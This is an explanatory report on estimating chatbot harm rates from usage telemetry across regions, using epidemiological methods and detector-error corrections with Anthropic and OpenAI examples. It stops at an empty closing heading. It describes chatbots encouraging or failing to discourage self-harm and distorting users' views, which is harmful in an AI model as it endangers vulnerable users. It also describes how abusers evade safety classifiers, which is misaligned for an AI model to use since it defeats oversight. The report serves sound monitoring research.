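# Monitoring AI Harms Through Usage Data When Access and Reporting Differ by Region

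## What is usage telemetry, and what does public health surveillance have to do with it?

People in many countries use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and some of that use leads to harm. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to draft phishing messages, or a chatbot might encourage a distressed user to self-harm. Usage telemetry is the record that chatbot companies keep of how people use their products, including the labels that software assigns to conversations.

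Statistics from telemetry can reveal a harm before any victim, journalist or regulator reports it. They can also mislead, especially in comparisons between countries, which differ in which products people can use, how well software recognises harm in the local language, and what companies must report. Epidemiologists are familiar with this kind of problem because clinics and laboratories detect only some cases of illness. Much of their method for counting disease also applies to monitoring AI harms.

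### What a developer records

According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects account details such as name, date of birth and payment information, and the prompts and files a user submits. It also collects the date and time of each request, the user's country and time zone, the device type, the features used and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. OpenAI works out the user's general area from that address. Anthropic also used IP addresses to locate users for the country figures it published in September 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025).

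Other fields come from software that processes the conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that uses a model to label and group conversations so that people see only aggregate results. The labels include language and topic. Safety classifiers, programs that score conversations for possible breaches of the usage rules, add further fields.

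The labels on a chat can be kept longer than its text. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. If a user deletes a chat that no system flagged, the company normally removes it from storage within 30 days. Analysts may therefore later have less material for studying what a classifier missed than what it caught.

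No single company sees all AI use. When a firm builds an application on another company's model, the application developer receives the usage data, and the company hosting the model also processes it (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). People can also run downloadable models on their own hardware, where usage data is hard to collect at scale.

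Outsiders see much less. Researchers can often watch behaviour on social media because people post in public, but people mostly use chatbots in private, one-on-one exchanges. Nicholas (2024) argues in *Grounding AI Policy* that this leaves policymakers to regulate AI without data on how people use it. He distinguishes chat logs (the messages and replies) from metadata such as timestamps, the version of the AI system, refusals and violations of the usage policy. Even a complete chat log can leave it unclear whether the use was harmful. In his example, a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment may be running a scam or may dread an awkward conversation about money.

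Anthropic (2026) concedes that only a handful of laboratories hold data on how people actually use AI. Researchers elsewhere can read the analyses these laboratories publish, which often address the laboratories' own questions, or study public collections of conversations, which over-represent casual use.

### From records to surveillance

In public health, surveillance means continuously collecting and analysing data on harm in a population so that someone can act on it. Usage telemetry counts as surveillance only if it is used this way. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) credits the modern practice to Alexander Langmuir, its first chief epidemiologist, who in 1963 described how to apply surveillance to populations instead of individual patients. AI companies do both kinds of work. They deal with individuals when they review a suspicious account and ban it, and they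 do surveillance in Langmuir's sense when they track how many users per 100,000 encounter a given harm each month and change the product if the figure rises.

Counting starts with a case definition, the written rule for what counts as one instance of the harm. For a disease, the rule may combine symptoms, laboratory results, time and place, and may grade cases as confirmed, probable or suspected. CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) points out that a shared definition makes figures from different places easier to compare.

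*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for monitoring AI harms. The analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as cases, and the period covered. The paper's worked example covers conversations over a calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A case is a conversation in which the AI system encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. "Fails to discourage" is open to interpretation, and two labelling systems that apply it differently would produce different totals from the same conversations.

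Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could occur, which here means the number of conversations in which users seek such support. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct count, so they estimated it from public figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to the estimated number of US chatbot users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly, they estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The count rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60 harmful conversations per 100 relevant ones to about 33. These estimates are rough because they extend one company's percentages to every chatbot on the market, but they show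 how a count can rise while the rate falls.

Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that show a harm in a given period. Incidence is the number of new cases in a period, usually relative to the population at risk. If one user receives harmful replies every week from March to May, that user appears in the prevalence figure for each of those weeks. Incidence by user counts the same person once, in March. Adding up weekly prevalence figures to estimate how many people were affected in a year would count that user about a dozen times.

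Three further terms describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a developer runs a classifier over 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 meet the case definition. The classifier flags 800 of these and 990 of the 99,000 harmless conversations.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 98,010 out of 99,000, or 99%.
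- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%.

More than half of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though it mistakenly flags only 1% of harmless conversations. There are so many harmless conversations that this 1% outnumbers the harmful conversations it flags.

### Four ways of finding cases

Passive surveillance relies on unprompted reports, such as a doctor telling the health department about a case of a notifiable disease. The AI counterparts are buttons for flagging a reply, complaints to the company, and public incident databases, which volunteers and organisations compile mostly from news stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched one of these databases for their self-harm question and found two matching incidents in 2024, both suicides. They estimated that there were millions of harmful conversations that year.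 The two figures measure very different levels of severity, but a harmful reply that leads to no physical injury rarely enters such a database.

Active case finding means looking for cases rather than waiting for someone to report them. German and colleagues describe a comparison in which Vermont's health department, which already received unsolicited reports from doctors, also telephoned a random sample of practices each week. In 1983, Kentucky spent about $4,300 on staff time and telephone bills to actively seek reports of hepatitis A. It found nine cases that it would have missed by relying on unsolicited reports, and it prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. A developer does something similar when it searches its telemetry for a harm that nobody has reported. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of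 Claude to produce spam for search engines. The pattern became clear only across many conversations, and Anthropic banned the network.

Sentinel surveillance collects data from a few chosen reporting sites. The textbook chapter *Surveillance* gives the example of influenza, for which selected sites supply positive specimens each year for genetic analysis. Health officials choose this method when they need good data but lack the resources to cover everyone. For AI, the nearest counterpart would be a standing panel of users, schools or clinics in each country that agree to share their chat records. Nicholas proposes that companies build tools for such donations. He also warns that people with the interest and skill to donate may differ from other users. Selecting the panel carefully could reduce this problem.

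Syndromic surveillance counts signs of illness, such as diarrhoea, without waiting for laboratory tests to confirm a diagnosis. This makes it faster but less certain. Similarly, a developer could watch for a sudden rise in refusals or in a type of request without first establishing that anyone came to harm. Outsiders can try something similar with public posts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of social media comments about AI to detect emerging harms. This approach can pick up possible harms as soon as people post about them, but it covers only people who choose to post, and their accounts are unverified.

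These methods complement each other. For example, a syndromic signal may prompt an active search, and a sentinel panel can show how much passive reporting misses.

### How to judge a surveillance system

Under the 2001 CDC guidelines, evaluators first judge whether a surveillance system is useful, meaning whether it helps prevent and control harm, and then assess nine attributes. The right-hand column below restates each attribute as a question about usage telemetry.

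| Attribute | Meaning in the CDC guidelines | Question for usage telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Plain structure, easy operation | How many steps lie between a conversation and a published figure? |
| Flexibility | Adapts to new needs at little cost | Can analysts add a new type of harm quickly? |
| Data quality | Complete and valid records | How often is the country or language missing or wrong? |
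| Acceptability | People and organisations are willing to take part | Do users allow analysis, and do companies publish the results? |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases detected; ability to notice outbreaks | How many true cases does the system miss, in each language? |
| Predictive value positive | Share of reported cases that are real | How many flags are false alarms? |
| Representativeness | Accurate picture by time, place and person | Which countries and groups are absent from the data? |
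| Timeliness | Speed between steps | How long after the harm can someone act? |
| Stability | Works reliably and is available when needed | Does monitoring continue through outages and staff cuts? |

Improving one attribute can worsen another. A classifier set to flag more conversations will usually catch more true cases but also raise more false alarms. How much each attribute matters depends on the system's purpose. In one system, health officials typically learned of a case of shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected others in turn, so the report came too late to prevent that spread. The same delay would hardly matter in a yearly estimate of disease burden.

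German and colleagues also note that a system with low sensitivity can still track a trend if its sensitivity stays about the same over time, but that differences in reporting between places can bias the data. A developer that misses 80% of cases every month can still see whether the harm is growing. If it misses 20% of cases in English and 80% in another language, however, it cannot treat the difference between the two counts as a difference in harm.

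### What makes up a count of recorded cases

A simple identity expresses the problem:

**recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × probability that a case is detected and recorded**

The harm rate is the number of true cases per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix this rate with the amount of exposure and the share of cases that come to light, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A rising count may mean that the product has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more of the harm is being noticed and reported.

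Take two hypothetical regions.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 2 million |
| True harms per 100,000 users | 20 | 60 |
| True harms | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 1,000 | 120 |
| Recorded cases per 100,000 users | 10 | 6 |

The raw counts make region A look more than eight times as bad as region B. Dividing by the number of users removes the effect of exposure, but region A still looks worse, with 10 recorded cases per 100,000 users against 6 in region B. A user in region B is actually three times as likely to come to harm. The recorded rates reverse the order because a case in region A is five times as likely to be recorded.

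An analyst who knew the share recorded in each region could correct the recorded rates by dividing by those shares, which gives 10/0.5 = 20 for region A and 6/0.1 = 60 for region B. Even without exact shares, the analyst could conclude that region B is more dangerous by showing that region A's share is more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times region B's.

A harmful conversation is recorded only if it takes place on a product whose records enter the analysis, the detector flags it, and the flagged case reaches the final count. Multiplying the shares that pass each step gives the recording probability. If half of the harmful conversations in region B enter the data, the detector flags 40% of those, and half of the flagged cases reach the count, the recording probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The count then misses nine in ten cases, even though no single step loses more than 60%. The identity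 also holds only if every recorded case is real, so the analyst has to remove false alarms before using it.

Outsiders can fill in most of the identity for self-driving cars tested on public roads in California. Companies must report collisions to the state, which also has records of the miles driven, so exposure is known and the reporting requirement raises the recording probability for collisions towards one. Abraham and colleagues use these reports as a benchmark for a database of incidents drawn from the media, in which cases appeared on average 170 days after the event. Chatbots have no equivalent of the state's mileage and collision records. Where the recording probability is close to zero, a region can have no recorded cases even when harm is common, so Abraham and colleagues do not treat a lack of recorded incidents as evidence of safety.

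### Where the comparison with disease holds, and where it may not

The comparison holds well for the arithmetic, which is the same whether a virus or a chatbot caused the harm. Health agencies and AI companies both count events in populations whose exposure they can only estimate, using reports that arrive late and incomplete.

The comparison with public health surveillance is weaker when people cause harm on purpose. Unlike a virus, a fraudster may deliberately avoid detection by rewording a request, switching to a language in which the classifier performs poorly, or moving to a model that nobody monitors. Better monitoring can therefore lower the recording probability. Mengesha and colleagues had a related difficulty when they applied their method to deliberate harms, because attackers do not declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. They reached no classification for cyberattacks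 or for deepfake scams, which use AI-generated imitations of real people.

A person scammed with the help of an AI product may never have used it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares studying AI's health effects through platform data to studying smoking through data on cigarette buyers alone. Telemetry can show a fraudster writing messages, but it generally cannot show who received them or who lost money. For harms like this, "harms per 100,000 users" measures how often users cause harm and is a poor measure of the risk to people living in a region.

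The exposure also changes in ways rarely seen in medicine. A developer can update a model overnight and alter what millions of people encounter, so last month's harm rate may apply to a version that has since been replaced. Use also has benefits, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use may help people whom heavy use would harm. Unlike a fall in influenza cases, a fall in chatbot use could therefore deprive some people of help they needed.

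The greatest difference is who does the measuring. Governments require reports on medicines and pollution, and those reports give independent researchers access to data that the manufacturer or polluter does not control. AI companies hold the telemetry on their own products and mostly decide what to release. If a company improves its detection in one country, it will record more cases there, and publishing the figures will make its product look more dangerous than the product of a competitor that did not check for harms. Commercial interests therefore directly affect the recording probability, which is the term in the identity that outsiders find hardest to check.

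## How do developers turn private conversations into statistics about harm?

AI developers hold far more conversations than their staff could read, and many contain private information. Anthropic and OpenAI both use language models to read them and publish only aggregate figures. Anthropic Insights mainly groups similar conversations and then describes each group, which can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI sorts messages into categories that its researchers wrote in advance, a method better suited to counting.

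### How Anthropic Insights works

Suppose a user asks Claude, in Portuguese, to write a text message telling people that customs is holding their parcel until they pay a fee. The pipeline that Tamkin and colleagues describe would turn this conversation into part of a statistic as follows.

Insights starts with a random sample. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, so each had the same chance of selection. In others, they sampled Claude's replies and then removed duplicate conversations. The second method favours long conversations. One with 40 replies is roughly 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with two, so a harm that develops over many messages will look more common than it is. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

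A model then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every conversation in the sample. Ordinary software can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent. Others need a language model, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform?" In 2024 the prompt for open-ended questions asked for at most two sentences, in English, without names or other proper nouns. The parcel conversation might become "The user asked for a text message requesting payment to release a parcel." The clustering uses only this sentence, not the original Portuguese. If the summarising model misses a piece of slang or a hint that the parcel does not exist, the later steps cannot recover it.

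Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so requests for fake parcel notices are close to requests for fake bank alerts and far from requests for recipes.

A standard algorithm, k-means, divides these points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this total small:

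**sum, over all conversations, of (distance from the conversation's point to the centre of its cluster)²**

Every conversation ends up in a cluster, even if it fits none well. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Claude then reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 of the closest summaries from outside it, and writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words. The parcel request might belong to a cluster named "Write fake delivery notices". Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

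To protect privacy, Insights prompts the model to leave out identifying details and discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A final model then removes any cluster whose description is still too specific. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. These steps can also remove a harm from the results if it affects only a few users, which is most likely in countries with few users.

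Running the whole process on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024, so a large developer can probably afford to repeat it often.

### How accurate it was in tests

Tamkin and colleagues checked the individual steps of the pipeline by hand. They also ran the pipeline on synthetic conversations that Claude had written on known topics, to see whether it sorted them correctly.

| What they checked | Material | Result |
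|---|---|---|
| Are the summaries accurate? | 100 random conversations and 100 that safety systems had flagged | 93% of the random and 98% of the flagged conversations |
| Do Claude's ratings of how concerning a conversation is match people's? | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
| Do conversations belong in their clusters? | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
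| Do ordinary conversations end up under the right topic? | 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 topics | 94% did |
| Do concerning conversations end up under the right topic? | 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 topics | 84% did |

For ordinary conversations, accuracy varied little across the 15 languages tested. It was 95.4% in English, 94.1% in Hindi, 93.9% in Arabic and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest. A gap of less than three percentage points would hardly affect a comparison between countries.

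Tamkin and colleagues published this breakdown by language only for ordinary conversations. Accuracy on concerning conversations was ten points lower overall and could vary more between languages. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with harmful material, which also made the synthetic data worse. Synthetic conversations may also contain less dialect, fewer misspellings and less mixing of languages than real ones. The test left out many widely spoken languages, including Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili.

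The test also measured whether the pipeline put a conversation under the right topic. A request for help committing fraud and an innocent question about fraud could both count as correctly sorted, so 94% accuracy doesn't mean the pipeline detects 94% of harmful conversations.

### What Anthropic has used it for

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that authorised staff can link this version's results back to individual accounts. In 2024 it also had no minimum group sizes, so Anthropic's safety team could examine clusters too small to appear in published research.

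Anthropic first used it to find coordinated abuse. Besides the spam network, Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but their requests were similar enough in meaning to fall into the same cluster. Staff reviewed the accounts before banning them, because Anthropic did not let clusters trigger bans automatically.

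Anthropic also ran the tool when it expected unfamiliar risks. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it clustered conversations in which Claude had done so and used the results to refine its safeguards. Before that year's US elections, it selected conversations about politics and voting and had staff examine the clusters. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as producing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. These cases show that clustering can help investigators find abuse, but they don't show how much abuse it missed.

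A third use was to find mistakes in Anthropic's other safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the classifiers had likely made errors in the clusters where they differed.

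Some of these errors were false positives, in which the classifiers flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. There were also false negatives. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked Claude to translate it.

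A classifier that overlooks harmful translations could distort comparisons between countries, because people translate more in some places than in others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that translation between Urdu and English was a distinctive use in Pakistan. Such a classifier would probably miss a larger share of harm in Pakistan than in a country where people mostly write in one language.

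This way of checking classifiers treats Claude's ratings as the truth, so it cannot detect errors that Claude and the classifiers share. If both fail to recognise a scam written in Yoruba, for example, both measures will be low and the cluster will look harmless. Only people who read the language, or reports from victims, could reveal the error.

Anthropic has changed the analysis tool since 2024. The original did not support analysis by geography, but by September 2025 Anthropic was publishing usage figures by country. It has also extended its privacy-preserving research to Claude Code, its programming tool, analysing about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Three outside research groups designed studies for the analysis tool in 2026. After a privacy test of the results, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum group sizes.

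### Finding harms and counting them

Clustering helps most when developers don't know what to look for. No single conversation in the spam network broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked conversations one at a time had no violations to flag.

A fixed classifier starts from a case definition. Its developer might ask of every conversation, "Does the user request a message that impersonates a delivery company, a bank or a public authority?" and count the positive answers. The developer can ask the same question in every month and country. Because the classifier, unlike a cluster, applies a fixed rule, people can test it by labeling a sample by hand and measuring its sensitivity and specificity.

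A classifier finds only what its question covers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the donated ChatGPT conversations into OpenAI's standard topics and also clustered them separately for each country. The clusters revealed religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and health and wellness in India and Brazil. OpenAI's broad category "Practical Guidance" does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. The donors were paid online workers and do not represent their countries. These were ordinary uses of ChatGPT, but the same problem would apply to harms. For example, a list written around scams common in the United States may leave out a type of fraud that is common in Nigeria.

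A developer can combine the methods by clustering conversations to discover a new kind of fraud, writing a case definition for it, and building a classifier to count it. Anthropic recommends a similar combination in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), with categorical classifiers to measure prevalence and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

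### Why cluster sizes are poor measures of prevalence

The same appendix contains Anthropic's guidance for the outside researchers on interpreting clusters. It strongly advises against treating a cluster as a precise measurement of how often a behaviour occurs.

A question can force the model to invent an answer. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where it behaved well. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. When the question is about harms, these invented answers produce clusters of problems even if most conversations in the sample were ordinary. An analyst can reduce the effect by allowing the answer "nothing notable", or by first using a separate classifier to select conversations.

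The prompts also favour finding harm. One instruction to Claude reads "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Anthropic describes this as favouring recall (sensitivity) over precision (positive predictive value), so the tool catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. That is reasonable for a safety team that will investigate each lead, but it inflates a count. Claude's own habits add to the effect, since it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Cluster names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the group, so a typical conversation may be milder than the name suggests.

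Many harms are rarer than the conversations that do not fit their clusters, which make up 3% of the total. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 3% is 7,500, while a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand accounts for only 250. If 125 of the misplaced conversations landed in that harm's cluster, they would inflate it by half.

Two runs on the same data also give different clusters, partly because Claude words its summaries differently each time. Suppose 600 conversations involve thoughts of self-harm. One run might put them all in a self-harm cluster, while the next might put 350 there and 250 in a cluster about distress after a break-up. An analyst comparing the self-harm clusters would see a 42% fall, although the conversations were the same. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish, so one cluster name can cover unrelated activities. Each conversation goes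 into only one cluster, so a conversation that begins with homework and ends with a disclosure of abuse may count only as homework. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered more than one topic.

For many harms, the accuracy figures from 2024 offer little assurance that developers' counts are correct. Tamkin and colleagues tested how well clusters described the topic of a conversation. They did not validate clusters based on how the model behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic warns against citing their figures for such clusters. Developers would need to judge behaviour or feelings to count much of the harm that interests them. For example, a labelling model has to assess a chatbot's behaviour to decide whether the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm.

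Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. These errors are hard to notice because nobody using the tool for research can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

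A prevalence figure needs a case definition that stays the same from one count to the next, and clusters don't provide one. The boundary of a cluster depends on which other conversations are in the sample, and Claude names the cluster only after the algorithm has drawn that boundary. If an analyst clusters conversations from Brazil and Japan separately, two clusters named "Seek emotional support" may contain different kinds of conversations, and their sizes would not be comparable. The lack of a cluster for a harm is also weak evidence that the harm is absent, since it may be too rare to form a cluster or may be spread across several others.

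### How OpenAI labels ChatGPT messages

OpenAI uses the fixed-category approach for its public statistics on ChatGPT. The current release is Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and excludes business accounts and the programming tool Codex.

According to the data dictionary for version 1.0, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages from adults' accounts each month and removes personal information. A language model then labels each message according to fixed instructions, using earlier messages as context. One label records whether the message relates to work. Another records whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work, or merely expressing something. A third assigns one of 24 topics, such as translation, computer programming, or relationships and personal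 reflection.

OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic usually counts conversations, which affects any comparison between their figures. If a user sends 30 messages about an eating disorder in one conversation, OpenAI could count up to 30 messages, while Anthropic would usually count one conversation.

None of the 24 topics is a type of harm. The request for a fake parcel notice would probably count as personal writing, along with birthday cards and cover letters. A message about suicidal thoughts might fall under relationships and personal reflection, where OpenAI's examples include a user who feels worried. The published topics therefore cannot show how common either harm is. To estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI needed a separate definition and detector.

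Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI protects privacy mainly through differential privacy, which adds random noise to its counts before it calculates the shares it publishes. The noise is large enough that the published figures would look almost the same with or without any particular message. To set the amount, OpenAI works out how much one message could change all the published tables combined. In version 1.0, a message could affect up to 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, which gives √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. Noise on this scale hardly affects a count of 50,000 messages but can obscure a count of 20. Anthropic did not use this method for Insights because formal guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. Both approaches hide rare events, because Anthropic drops or merges small groups and OpenAI's noise obscures them.

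OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages, so they had to check the model's labels on messages from WildChat, comparing them with labels assigned by people. This tests whether the instructions work in general, but it cannot establish how often the model mislabels ChatGPT's own traffic, where topics and languages may differ. Anthropic's experience with WildChat suggests that the difference can matter.

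Labelling conversations is difficult partly because people disagree about the labels. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a model that classifies conversations by area of life. Two people labelled the same conversations without seeing the model's answers. Agreement among the two people and the model, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.605, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other. In such a case, a better model would not help much, and the researchers would need to write clearer categories.

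OpenAI's instructions define "expressing" loosely, as any message that asks for neither information nor a task. A request that the model fails to recognise can therefore end up in that category. Suppose people would label 100 out of 1,000 messages as expressing, and the model labels 80 of these plus 120 others. Its count would be 200, twice the human count. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same label to their donated conversations and report that expressing grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth of the total or more in every country. Part of that growth could be misclassified requests if users began phrasing them in ways the model recognises less often.

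## How common is a rare harm when the detector makes mistakes?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, all below 0.2%. When a harm is this rare, small errors by the detector can double or halve the estimate and distort comparisons between languages.

### OpenAI's estimates

The figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

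| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Adding the three user shares would count some people twice, because one user can show more than one sign. The two suicide figures use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of such messages per affected user.

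OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that slight changes in measurement can noticeably alter the results. It described the figures as initial estimates and expected them to change as its definitions and methods improved. It said it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but it did not publish its detectors' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the figures for errors. It gave one overall figure for each sign, with no breakdown by country or language.

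OpenAI's later publications on mental health have mostly been about how its models respond. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new prevalence figures. By September, when OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) introduced tests of chatbots' replies, the number of users had passed one billion. Multiplying the old 0.15% by the new total gives 1.5 million people, but the increase comes entirely from growth in users. By October OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use, according to Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, but figures for one age group cannot update the estimates for all users.

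Anthropic has measured a different kind of harm by looking for conversations in which Claude could severely distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that a partner is manipulative without asking any questions first. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found this potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for views of reality (0.08%), 1 in 2,100 for value judgements (0.05%) and 1 in 6,000 for actions (0.02%). These figures are also not broken down by country. Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users and messages, so the figures can't be used to judge which company's product is safer.

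### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Medical tests make mistakes too, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language models that label data. The detector's flags come from two groups, the true cases it catches and the harmless cases it flags by mistake:

**flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

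Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

**flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)**

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms, and the bottom mainly makes up for the cases that the detector missed.

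Suppose a million people use a chatbot in each of two languages, and 1,500 users in each language (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. The table shows what a detector would flag at different levels of accuracy. All values are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged share | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 1,350 | 499 | 0.185% | 27% |
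| 50% | 99.95% | 750 | 499 | 0.125% | 40% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 1,350 | 1,997 | 0.335% | 60% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 750 | 1,997 | 0.275% | 73% |

If the detector has a sensitivity of 90% in the first language and 50% in the second, with a specificity of 99.95% in both, flagged rates of 0.185% and 0.125% make the second language look about a third safer. The correction removes this difference. It gives (0.00185 − 0.0005) / 0.8995 for the first language and (0.00125 − 0.0005) / 0.4995 for the second, which both come to 0.15%.

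Specificity matters even more than sensitivity. Lowering it from 99.95% to 99.8% quadruples the false alarms, and about 60% of the flags are then false even at 90% sensitivity. If the detector had 90% sensitivity in both languages but a specificity of 99.95% in the first and 99.8% in the second, the harm would look 81% more common in the second language. A gap of 0.15 percentage points in specificity would therefore distort the comparison more than a gap of 40 points in sensitivity.

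Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They measure the share of views that go to content breaking Pinterest's rules. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the measured prevalence were 0.15%, it would apply the correction once the false alarm rate reached about 0.015%, which is a specificity of about 99.985%.

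False alarms also accumulate when a developer counts users instead of conversations. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 has a specificity of 99.99% for conversations. If its errors were independent, each week it would wrongly flag about 0.2% of users who have 20 harmless conversations a week. Its specificity for these users would then be 99.8%, and it would be lower in countries where people chat more often.

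Outsiders cannot tell how far off OpenAI's estimates might be without knowing its detector's error rates. If 0.15% were the share of users flagged, before any correction for errors, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would imply a true prevalence of 0.056%. A detector that caught only half the cases but never raised a false alarm would imply 0.30%. Among 800 million users, those rates correspond to about 445,000 and 2.4 million people.

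### When the correction goes wrong

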